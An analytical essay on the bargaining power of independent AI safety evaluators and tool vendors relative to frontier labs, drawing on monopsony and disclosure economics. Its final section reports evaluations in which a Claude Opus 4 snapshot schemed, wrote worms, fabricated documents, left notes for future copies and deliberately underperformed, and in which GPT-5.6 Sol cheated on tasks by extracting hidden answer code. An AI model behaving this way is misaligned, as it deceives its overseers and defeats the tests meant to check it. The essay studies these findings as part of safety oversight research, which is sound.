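# Can independent safety vendors influence frontier AI labs when the labs are nearly their only buyers?

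## Who supplies safety work to frontier labs, and who pays for it

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and they also bring in safety vendors. These are outside businesses and nonprofits that test models, attack their safeguards, study how they work inside and monitor them in use. The lab usually chooses the vendor, decides what it may see and often pays it, so it is fair to doubt whether a vendor can get a lab to do anything the lab did not already want to do.

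The doubt has mattered more since September 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, under public and political pressure, committed that month to bringing independent evaluators into their companies with "employee-like" privileges.

### Tools, findings and credibility

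Some vendors supply tools, meaning software that the customer runs. In *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn gives the example of Goodfire, which builds tools for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal computations do. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which sells Watcher, a tool for monitoring coding agents (AI systems that write and run code). According to Apollo's *AI Agent Monitoring* page, Watcher judges each action before it runs, blocks risky ones with a stated reason and keeps an audit trail. Apollo operated under a nonprofit sponsor until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026).

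Other vendors, the evaluators, mainly supply findings about a model or a lab. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. In 2026 it published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, along with reviews of parts of Anthropic's risk reports. Irregular, a company, tests models' hacking ability by giving them exercises, and OpenAI names it as one of its external cybersecurity testing partners.

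A lab that hires an evaluator also gets credibility with outsiders. Users, investors, insurers and policymakers want to know whether a lab's safeguards exist and work, but much of the evidence is confidential and takes an expert to read. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone independent must therefore examine the private evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on. A lab cannot produce this credibility in-house, however many safety researchers it employs, but it can easily damage it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence, or at least how independent it looks. An evaluator therefore has some bargaining power if the lab cares what outsiders think.

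### Paying a vendor and letting it in

A lab can refuse to pay a vendor, and it can refuse to give the vendor any access. A vendor that doesn't need the lab's money can still depend entirely on the lab for access, but people often don't distinguish between the two when they discuss "independence".

METR, the clearest example, is funded by donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and declines gifts from frontier lab employees. It does use model access and large numbers of free tokens from labs, which measure use of their models in these units of text. Refusing a lab's money protects METR's budget from that lab, but METR still depends on the lab for access to its unreleased models.

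Much of this work depends on access that only the lab can give. Public versions of a model normally carry safeguards, so a tester who asks one to plan a cyberattack may learn only that it refuses. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave outside testers of GPT-5 early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, a direct view of the model's written reasoning. The reasoning matters because a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and testers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model did so or lacks the ability.

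OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. But its other terms are strict. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy before approving it. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, its confidential information includes the outputs of any unreleased model, whatever the vendor discovers by using that model, and the terms of the contract. So until a model is released, OpenAI decides whether anyone else hears of a worrying finding about it, even though that is when the finding could do the most good.

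OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these clauses. According to Brundage and colleagues, labs usually grant this sort of access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that outside evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the lab controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator to work unpaid or commissions and pays for the work.

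Some evidence from a very different setting supports the same conclusion. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who designed the evaluations in twelve African AI evaluation projects, and who controlled the models, computing power, data and funding they used. Evaluators who designed the evaluation but didn't control the resources never reached more than partial independence. The paper treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, but counts credits from an AI provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR controls its grants but not its tokens or its access. The sample is small, and most of the projects had little in common with pre-release testing at a lab, so the finding is suggestive at best. The mechanism is still plausible. An evaluator who needs access to the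 next model has a reason to avoid findings that might annoy the lab, even if no one there makes a threat.

As a partial remedy, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes settling access rights before a review starts. This would make it harder for a lab to narrow access midway or stop an evaluator from following up a concerning result, though the lab could still decline to sign the agreement.

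### Are labs the only buyers?

Some safety products clearly have a market beyond frontier labs. Any company that lets AI agents write its code might want a monitor like Watcher. Hobbhahn points to problems that affect both ordinary businesses and labs, such as models that leak private information or give way to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The potential market is big. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function, though this doesn't measure their willingness to pay for safety.

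For other work, the lab is the only possible customer, because only it can commission a test of its unreleased model or a review of its confidential risk analysis. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models might be glad to know the result, but it could not have commissioned the work.

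Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, writes in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that the company sells mainly to researchers and that safety startups often have few possible customers. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a founder at Coordinal Research found it hard to name areas outside cybersecurity and evaluations where important safety work also has a large enough market.

Money does come from elsewhere:

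- Donors can support an evaluator on a serious scale, as when METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.
- Governments pay for some expertise directly, and a small part of METR's income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.
- Enterprises can buy monitoring and security products for the AI agents they use, which is the broader market that Apollo Research intends to reach after starting with companies at the frontier of agent development or use.

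The premise that labs are nearly the only buyers is too strong for tools but about right for work on unreleased models and internal systems. Income from other sources helps a vendor survive the loss of a lab's contract, which makes it easier to deliver bad news, but it doesn't give the vendor access to those models and systems. Even a vendor that works for an enterprise may lack the access it needs. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies that deploy other firms' models rarely have the developer information needed for a thorough evaluation.

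### Four grades of influence

A vendor influences a lab when the lab changes its safeguards, reports, release decisions or standing rules in a way it would not have without the vendor. This is hard to show because labs have their own safety teams and may already have been planning the changes a vendor recommends.

| Grade of influence | What would show it | What would not be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
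| The lab adopts a tool | The lab confirms that the tool runs in its regular work, and that it had no equivalent | A pilot project, or the lab's name on the vendor's website |
| The lab changes a safeguard or report | A dated recommendation, and a later version that differs on that point | Thanks to the vendor in a published report |
| The lab alters or delays a release | A release plan from before the finding, a different release after it, and a stated reason | A long gap between the test and the release |
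| The lab changes a standing rule | The policy's text before and after, with a record of where the new wording came from | A policy that resembles the vendor's proposal |

Tool adoption is the easiest grade of influence to reach and the least informative about safety, since a lab can use a tool in ways the vendor did not intend. The 2025 review of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and modify), is a good example of evidence that outsiders changed a lab's report or method. OpenAI had trained the model towards dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, to estimate how far a malicious user could push it. Repeating those runs would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final training procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons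 for rejecting the others. METR published its own account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up that October, so readers can compare the two accounts, including on the rejected recommendations. The review changed how OpenAI measured the risk, but OpenAI's account does not describe any change to the release.

Evidence that a finding changed a release is harder to find, because the original plan is usually an internal document. OpenAI says in its post that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but it doesn't name a release that a finding delayed or changed.

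METR makes its largest claim of influence about labs' standing rules. It prototyped an approach in which a developer strengthens its safeguards as measured capabilities rise, and it says that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. The timing is consistent with that claim. METR wrote in favour of such policies in September 2023, and by February 2025 its list of companies with published frontier safety policies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. However, those companies might have written similar policies without METR, and the claim comes from METR itself. If it is even partly right, an organisation that took no money from labs helped shape the rules they set for themselves.

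### Whether selling to labs improves them or bends the seller

People who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether to start companies to do so. Hobbhahn gives the fullest argument in favour, which depends on overlap between what customers will pay for and what reduces extreme risks. Hobbhahn expects AI systems capable of automating AI research to be scaled-up versions of today's, so a monitor or evaluation pipeline from 2026 would still be useful for them. Methods should also carry over between problems. For example, better access controls keep out human intruders and would help contain a misaligned model. Where commercial demand and safety needs overlap, sales bring in real-world data and fast feedback, and investors can supply money on a scale that donors may not match. In January 2026, Hobbhahn guessed that an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on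 computing for automated safety work that year or the next.

Petersson also argues that safety vendors have some bargaining power, because there is so little competition in AI safety that a customer who turns down a good product has no alternative. This argument is weaker when the customer is a lab, which can often build the product itself.

Kat Woods argues in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* that nonprofits "slightly distort your incentives" and that for-profits do so "massively". A donor to a safety nonprofit usually wants the world to be safer, while a customer wants its own problem solved. Woods advises founders to try the nonprofit route first but does not rule out companies. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, the Coordinal founder reports hearing a harsher complaint, that evaluation firms do "the homework for the labs" and make the labs look safe.

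*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* sets out the historical objection to for-profit AI safety using the example of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit with an explicit commitment to safety, added a for-profit arm in 2019, and had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing by 2024. This is weak evidence about vendors because OpenAI built frontier models, and a company that builds them faces different pressures from one that tests them.

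Hobbhahn warns that commercial pressure can pull a firm away from safety work. Labs that buy its safety evaluations may also ask for capability evaluations and for training environments that make models more capable, and this work pays better. Or the labs may be too small a market, so the firm moves to enterprise products with no clear bearing on extreme risks. At each step, someone can argue that the extra revenue will fund more safety work later. Hobbhahn admits that it is hard to tell when that argument is true, and that broad demand for safety monitoring, the most promising of the products Hobbhahn lists, remains unverified.

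Both camps agree that a vendor will tend to make what its buyer wants. How much this matters depends on what the vendor sells. A lab will suffer from attacks its monitor misses, so it has a real, though incomplete, interest in buying a good one. But it may be content with a flattering evaluation, since the harm falls on people who relied on the result and had no part in the contract. The argument for safety startups is therefore much stronger for those that sell tools than for those that sell findings.

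Apollo Research now deals in both. To guard against drifting from its mission, it has reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board currently has three seats, so the other two directors could outvote this one unless the role includes a veto, and Apollo's announcement doesn't mention one.

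## What economics predicts for a seller with few buyers

Economists have studied markets with few buyers mostly to explain prices. The same reasoning applies to other terms of a deal, such as access and the right to publish, and it helps predict when an evaluator will report bad news.

### One buyer

A monopsony is a market with one buyer. Joan Robinson analysed it in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). The chapter *Monopsony* (1969 edition) starts from the principle that a buyer keeps buying until the value of one more unit equals its cost. For a small buyer, that cost is the market price. A sole buyer has to raise the price to attract more supply. If it pays every seller the same price, it also pays more for the units it would have bought anyway.

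Suppose one lab buys ten days of testing at $1,000 a day, and testers would supply 10 per cent more days if the price rose by 5 per cent. The lab must then pay $1,050 for each of the eleven days to get one more, so its bill rises from $10,000 to $11,550. The extra day costs the lab $1,550, although the tester who supplies it receives only $1,050. The lab will stop at ten days unless the eleventh is worth at least $1,550 to it.

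The general rule uses the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity on offer when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the price is w, a small extra purchase costs the buyer w for the new unit plus w/e in higher payments on all the others. The buyer sets this total equal to the marginal value v, the value of the last unit it buys:

v = w(1 + 1/e), so w = v × e/(1 + e)

With an elasticity of 2, as in the example, the seller gets two thirds of the marginal value. The seller gets half with an elasticity of 1, and nearly all of it when the elasticity is very high.

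The available estimates come from wages. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, report that most estimates of the elasticity of labour supply to a single employer lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. In the simple model, workers would then receive between half and four fifths of what their work adds. The method matters a good deal. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) reports a median of 1.4 for direct estimates, which implies 58 per cent, while another estimate puts the shortfall at only about 12 per cent. Noll (2004), in *"Buyer Power" and Economic Policy*, applies the theory to suppliers of goods as well, and notes that the US government sued the grocery chain A&P over its treatment of suppliers.

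Caldwell and colleagues stress that a buyer's power depends on how readily sellers would leave, not only on the number of buyers. A very large employer may have little power if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes. A security tester who could just as well work for banks is therefore in a decent position even if only three labs exist, while a researcher who cares about frontier models in particular is in a worse one. Azar and Marinescu (2024) explain in *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* that workers accept lower pay from a job that offers something else they value. Access to an unreleased model is one such benefit, so labs can probably pay safety-minded evaluators less than they would have to pay people who were indifferent to the work.

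### A few buyers, each facing a few sellers

Because there are several frontier labs, the market is closer to an oligopsony, which has a few large buyers, than to a monopsony. In the standard model, each buyer chooses how much to buy while taking account of the others. Azar and Marinescu show that the gap between marginal value and price, as a fraction of the price, then equals the buyer's market share divided by the elasticity of supply to the whole market. If the elasticity is 2, the gap with a single buyer is one half, so the seller gets two thirds of the marginal value, as before. With three equal buyers, the gap is one sixth and the seller gets six sevenths of the marginal value, or about 86 per cent. If the buyers instead bid against each other on price for identical work, two are enough to push the price up to marginal value, though Azar and Marinescu note that economists generally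 consider this version unrealistic for labour markets.

So a second or third lab helps vendors a lot on price, provided that the labs want the same thing. The labs do compete for the same scarce testers, but a test of OpenAI's next model is of little use to Google DeepMind, and perhaps only one or two vendors could do it well. The market for a given assessment is therefore close to a bilateral monopoly, in which one buyer and one seller bargain over terms.

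Toxvaerd's *Bilateral Monopoly Revisited* treats pure monopsony as a special case of bargaining, in which the two sides settle only a price per unit and one of them then chooses the quantity. Under monopsony, the buyer buys too little in order to keep the price down. Bargaining over price and quantity together removes this problem, because the two sides then choose the quantity that is best for the pair. But the best amount of testing for a lab and its vendor may still be too little for everyone else, because the people an unsafe model might harm take no part in the bargaining.

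### Splitting the gain from a deal

*The Bargaining Problem* (John Nash, 1950) treats bargaining and bilateral monopoly as a single problem. Each side has a fallback payoff, which is what it gets without a deal. A deal is worth making only if it gives the two sides more in total than their fallbacks, and they bargain over how to divide the extra. In the simplest case, where the sides can transfer money freely and have equal bargaining strength, they split it evenly.

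A monitoring tool might be worth 10 to a lab and cost the vendor 3 to supply. The lab could build a cruder tool itself, for a payoff of 4. The vendor has no other use for its time, so its fallback is 0. A deal creates 10 − 3 = 7, which is 3 more than the two fallbacks together. Each side gets its fallback plus half of that 3, so the lab pays a fee of 4.5, which leaves it with 5.5 and the vendor with 1.5.

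In general, the fee is half of (value to the lab + vendor's remaining cost − lab's fallback + vendor's fallback). Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Situation | Fee | Lab's payoff | Vendor's payoff after all costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| The vendor has other work worth 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| The vendor has already spent the whole 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
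| The lab has no way to build its own tool | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A second vendor offers an identical tool | 3 | 7 | 0 |

In the last row, the fee falls to cost because each vendor would rather undercut the other than lose the sale. Other industries offer some evidence for this effect. Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, cites two studies of medicines and hospital services in which large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed. The lack of competition that Petersson points to therefore helps safety vendors, though a lab could still build its own tool. Snyder also describes models in which a larger buyer gets a lower price because its threat to make the product itself is more credible, and few software buyers could make that threat as credibly as a frontier lab.

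Income from elsewhere, the second row, raises a vendor's fallback only if the vendor would lose that income by accepting the deal. An evaluator with one team of testers can threaten to send the team to another lab. A software company can't make the same threat, because it can sell copies to both labs, and a deal with one doesn't change its sales to the other.

Other income still helps the software company, because it makes a failed negotiation less frightening. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) models two sides that each choose how tough to be. Being tougher brings a larger share but a greater risk that the talks collapse. Two similar sides split the gain evenly, while a more risk-averse side gets less. A startup that would go bankrupt without a contract has good reason to be risk-averse, and a lab negotiating one contract among hundreds does not. If the vendor got only a fifth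 of the gain in the starting case, the fee would be 3.6.

A vendor can also take part of its share in something other than money. Suppose it asks for a direct view of the model's reasoning, which is worth 2 to the vendor but means a loss of 1 to the lab in staff time and worry. The total gain rises from 3 to 4, each side gets 2, and the fee falls from 4.5 to 3, so the vendor in effect pays for access by accepting a lower fee. If the lab's loss from the same term were 3, the term would shrink the total gain, and the lab would not agree to it at any fee the vendor would accept.

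A vendor with bargaining power could influence a lab by accepting a lower fee in exchange for changes in the lab's practice, but its investors may prefer the higher fee. Donors to a nonprofit are more likely to prefer the changes. But a nonprofit that charges nothing has no fee to reduce, so it has to offer the lab something else of value, mainly the credibility of its findings.

### After the vendor has invested

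In the third row of the table, the vendor does the same work as in the starting case but earns nothing, only because it has paid its costs before the two sides bargain. The lab can ignore those costs, because the vendor will accept any fee above what it could get by walking away. Economists call it hold-up when one side presses its partner for better terms after the partner has made an investment that is worth little elsewhere.

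*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press to illustrate how a buyer can force down the price once a seller has invested. The owner installs the press for a publisher that agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. The best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment to just above $3,500. The owner would lose money but do no better by refusing. If there were no second publisher, the owner's only alternative would be to move the press, which would bring in $1,000 a day. The first publisher could then push the payment down to about $2,500, enough to cover the running costs plus that $1,000.

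Competition at the start does not prevent this. Many press owners may have bid for the contract, but after the installation only one has a press on the site. Oliver Williamson called this the problem of small numbers after the contract. A safety vendor is in a similar position once it connects its software to one lab's internal systems or designs a set of tests around one lab's model. Spirit AeroSystems, which built fuselages for Boeing, shows how a supplier this dependent on one customer can end up with worse prices.

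A vendor that expects hold-up may not invest. If the tool in the example cost 3.5 to build and the lab could wait to bargain until the vendor had built it, the fee would still be 3 and the vendor would lose 0.5. The vendor would do better not to build the tool, even though building it would leave the two sides 2.5 better off in total. Vendors will probably build generic tools that they can sell to anyone, and do too little work on problems that arise inside only one lab.

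Hold-up can also work against the buyer. The press owner can report sudden breakdowns when the publisher has a newspaper to get out. Klein and colleagues suggest this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait, generally don't. If a lab disbanded its own monitoring team and came to rely on a vendor's tool, it would lose its fallback of 4. The fee would then be 5, even with the vendor's costs already spent, leaving the vendor a profit of 2, more than in the starting case. By the same reasoning, labs will probably want to own the tools they depend on every day and be more willing to leave an occasional assessment to outsiders.

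A long-term contract can protect both sides, but it can't list everything that might happen, and enforcing it in court is slow and expensive. Businesses therefore often rely on each other's fear of losing future trade. That fear protects a safety vendor less than it protects a supplier with hundreds of potential customers. A lab that treats one vendor badly may get a poor reputation among the others, but they can hardly refuse to deal with one of their few possible buyers.

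The usual alternative to a contract is for one side to buy the other. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), followed by Hart and John Moore (1990), explained that no contract covers every situation, and the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Ownership therefore strengthens the owner's incentive to invest and weakens the other side's. A lab that buys a monitoring company no longer has to worry that the company will withhold its software, but the people who built the software can no longer threaten to withhold it or decide to sell it to a rival lab.

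The same reasoning applies to an evaluator that stays independent, because the lab still owns the model. If a test turns up something the contract didn't anticipate, the lab decides whether the evaluator may look further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreeing on access rights in advance, which leaves fewer of these decisions to the lab.

Buyer power can encourage investment. In *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency*, Inderst and Wey model a supplier that can invest in lowering its costs. They find that large buyers give it more reason to invest, because they have better alternatives and the supplier has to improve its offer to keep them. For safety vendors, this probably applies better to tools than to evaluations, since a lab may be content with a flattering report.

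### Countervailing power

John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1952 that power on one side of a market tends to create power on the other side that checks it. Snyder recounts the examples of a national grocery chain that won discounts from food producers and car makers that won them from steel companies. In AI safety the large firms are already the buyers, so the equivalent would be vendors gaining power by merging or by jointly refusing to work without certain terms.

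George Stigler objected in 1954 that Galbraith had not explained why two powerful groups would compete away their excess gains instead of sharing them. Later work gives the objection some support. In the model in *Multilateral Market Power in Input-Output Networks* (2026), consumers do worse when firms have power over both their suppliers and their customers than when they have power over only one. The American Antitrust Institute's *Countervailing Power* (2020) warns that concentrated firms at two levels of a supply chain share an incentive to exclude rivals and charge consumers more. Snyder's review also covers models in which stronger buyers lead to higher consumer prices, and adds that economists have not agreed on a single model of this kind of bargaining.

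Stigler's objection is about right when vendors bargain over fees, because a vendor that uses its bargaining power to get a higher fee only moves money from the lab to itself. The objection is too strong when vendors bargain over safeguards. Outsiders gain if a vendor uses its power to get a safeguard fixed or a finding published, but they may lose if the vendor and the lab both profit from an endorsement that means little.

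### When an evaluator reports a bad finding

An evaluator that finds something bad can tell the lab in private, which is usually safe, since the lab has reasons to want to know. Telling the public is riskier. The evaluator gains reputation with people who value candour, but the lab may not hire it again. In a simple model, it reports publicly if

reputational gain > chance that the lab drops it × value of the lab as a client

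Suppose an evaluator gains 1 from speaking up but has a 0.5 chance of losing the lab as a client if it does. If the lab is worth 6 to the evaluator, the expected loss is 3, so the evaluator stays silent. If the lab is worth only 1, the expected loss is 0.5 and an equally honest evaluator speaks up. The gain and the expected loss are equal when the lab is worth 2.

An evaluator that takes no fee still values a lab as a client because it wants access to the lab's next model, so declining payment lowers the right-hand side of the inequality but not to zero. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models also risk legal threats.

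Linda DeAngelo analysed a version of this problem for financial auditors in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). As Simunic and Stein (1986) explain in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, DeAngelo assumed that auditors learn about a client over time. They therefore bid below cost for the first year and make the money back later, and the prospect of those later profits gives the client leverage over them. But an auditor caught being lenient with one client could lose its other clients too, and that risk discourages leniency. Larger audit firms should therefore be more independent, because they have more clients to lose.

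Having several AI labs as clients protects an evaluator that criticises one of them only if the other labs value candour. Suppose an evaluator has six clients worth 1 each. If only the criticised lab might drop it, with a probability of 0.5, the expected loss from speaking up is 0.5, and the evaluator speaks up. If all six dislike bad publicity and might drop it together, with the same probability, the expected loss is 3, the same as if it had one client worth 6.

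Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether auditors go easy on important clients. They looked at individual offices of the Big Five accounting firms, where the average client made up about 8 per cent of an office's business, measured by clients' sales. Among 2,439 US companies in possible financial trouble, an office's large clients were more likely to receive a warning from their auditor that they might not survive. Reynolds and Francis attributed this to the cost of lawsuits and to the greater damage that a failed audit of a large client would do to an auditor's reputation.

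The result challenges the idea that an assessor who depends on a client will always keep quiet about its problems, but it transfers poorly to AI. Public companies must have an audit, so a client that drops its auditor has to find another, and investors can sue an auditor that missed something. A lab can often do without an outside evaluation, and one lab may supply far more than 8 per cent of an evaluator's work. Field experiments with pollution auditors offer more direct evidence on what happens when the assessed company no longer chooses and pays its assessor.

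A lab can also benefit from a close relationship with its evaluator without anyone hiding a finding. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates what happens when an evaluator gives favoured companies early access and extra entries on a leaderboard. One simulated company was well placed to use the extra entries, so it gained about 8 percentage points of market share on average while putting slightly less into safety. This is only a simulation, but the paper cites a similar real case, in which Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

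### When a lab gains by granting a publication right

A publication right lets an evaluator publish its findings without the lab's approval of the conclusions. A lab may agree to one because outsiders have little reason to trust praise from an evaluator that could not have published criticism.

Suppose an endorsement is worth 8 to the lab if the evaluator has the right and 2 if it doesn't, and the expected cost of a bad finding is 3. Granting the right nets the lab 8 − 3 = 5, while refusing nets it 2, so the lab grants the right. It will grant the right whenever the gain in credibility, here 6, exceeds the expected cost of a bad finding.

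That expected cost differs between labs. If a published bad finding costs 10, an expected cost of 3 means the lab sees a 30 per cent chance of one. A lab that saw a 70 per cent chance would net only 1 by granting the right, so it would refuse. The labs that most expect a bad finding are therefore the least likely to agree, and outsiders can learn something from a refusal.

Economists have a general theory of this, which *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026) traces to Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman in 1981. In a simple example, there are three equally common types of lab, whose safety is worth 0, 5 or 10 to customers, and each lab can prove its type for free. If all of them stay silent, customers assume the average, 5, so the best lab gains by proving that it is worth 10. Customers then assume that a silent lab is worth 2.5 on average, so the middle lab proves its type too. Only the worst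 lab has no reason to speak, and customers can infer from a lab's silence that it is the worst type.

People sometimes reason this way. In the experiment in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), sellers in some markets could disclose a certificate of quality. Where products were riskier and neither seller disclosed one, buyers bought less often than in markets without certificates. Where products were better, more than 90 per cent bought regardless. A lab that customers already trust may therefore lose little by not disclosing.

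If outsiders come to expect testing, going without an evaluation becomes worse for a lab, so the evaluator can ask for more, much as in the fourth row of the bargaining table. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) describes an asset owner who would prefer that nobody expected a test but has to pay for one because the market treats silence "with prejudice".

But the evaluator may not use that power to tell people more, so demand for evaluations doesn't guarantee that they are informative. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier can take almost all the value of certification while revealing almost nothing. In the example with three types of lab, suppose a certifier gives the same certificate to any lab that pays. If customers assume that a lab without a certificate is worth 0 and a lab with one is worth the average of 5, every lab will pay up to 5 for a certificate that contains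 no information about its quality. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) reaches a related result, in which noisy ratings stay in wide use and the certifier's fee can rise with the noise.

A publication right also leaves the lab free not to hire the evaluator again, so the evaluator with a client worth 6 may still keep quiet. But if a problem comes to light later, the evaluator can't say that the lab prevented it from publishing. If this raises its reputational stake from 1 to 4, speaking up becomes worthwhile, since the expected loss is still 3. A multi-year contract that the lab can't cancel over a finding would also help, by lowering the chance that the evaluator loses the client.

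This depends on outsiders being able to see the contract. If they can't, and they value every endorsement at 5, a lab that grants the right nets 5 − 3 = 2, while a lab that secretly refuses keeps 5, so every lab refuses. Once outsiders work this out, they value endorsements at only 2. A lab that would have granted the right and netted 5 under a visible contract now gets 2, because it can't show that its evaluator is free to speak. OpenAI's standard confidentiality clause, which covers the contract's own terms, can cause this problem, although OpenAI has eased it by publishing excerpts.

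An evaluator's reputation can partly substitute for a contract that outsiders can read. Simunic and Stein argue that an auditor's credibility rests on its brand name because outsiders can't observe the details of an audit. If an evaluator publicly refused all work without a right to publish, outsiders could infer the terms from its name alone, as long as the evaluator could afford to turn down labs that rejected that condition.

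## What outside testing has changed at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has led Anthropic to correct claims in its risk reports, and outside red-teamers have led OpenAI to patch its safeguards. No public evidence clearly shows that either lab has delayed or changed a release because of an outside finding. The closest case is from 2025, when Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4.

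### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic says in the model's system card, its published account of how it tested the model, that it hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo tested an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved before training was complete, for willingness and ability to sabotage and deceive. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and in some of them deceiving people would help it reach that goal.

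The snapshot covertly worked against its developers' intentions far more readily than any other model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also deliberately underperform when a high score would have led to its withdrawal. Apollo judged that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised against deploying it either publicly or inside Anthropic.

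Anthropic thought the main cause was the snapshot's severe tendency to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). It worked on this problem before releasing a later version in May 2025. Anthropic agreed that the increase in scheming since Claude Sonnet 3.7 was "highly concerning", but said the absolute level of risk was hard to judge because the tests were artificial, with company names like "SocialMedia Co."

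Apollo deserves little of the credit for the change. Anthropic says Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen, so it would probably have fixed the problem anyway. In its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) adds that early alignment evaluations influenced how much harmlessness training it used and how far that training emphasised system prompts, but it doesn't separate Apollo's evaluations from its own. Apollo most likely strengthened the case for a fix already under way, which is weak evidence that its testing changed a safeguard. There is no evidence here that the testing changed a release, because nothing suggests Anthropic had planned to release the snapshot, and labs routinely replace early versions with later ones.

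Apollo also never confirmed that the fix worked. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and inferred from similar scenarios of its own that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. It could not easily have rerun the tests itself, because Apollo had not shared their full details. Withholding them makes sense, since a lab that has them could train its model to pass. But Anthropic could have hired Apollo again, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that not doing so was "a strange choice". Under a contract that guaranteed a retest after any serious finding, Apollo would have checked whether the fix worked.

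Apollo's later work for Anthropic suggests that the lab doesn't require Apollo's approval to release a model. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The paper doesn't give Apollo's reason.

The same page lists 16 assessments between August 2024 and July 2026, of which 12 were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. These figures count system cards, not income, but they suggest Apollo's evaluation work depends heavily on one lab. If OpenAI stopped inviting it, Apollo would lose most of its chances to test unreleased models.

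### OpenAI's safeguards and releases

Apollo's most recent listed assessment is of GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026. OpenAI reports in the system card that Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. In 16 per cent of samples, the model's output stated that it was in an alignment test, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. It may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without mentioning it. In one test of sandbagging, the model completely misread what Apollo was measuring in about 70 per cent of samples. In another sandbagging test, an incentive to answer wrongly did not lower its accuracy.

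We can learn little about Apollo's influence from a reassuring result like this, because OpenAI could go ahead as planned. METR's result for the same model was more awkward. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded those attempts.

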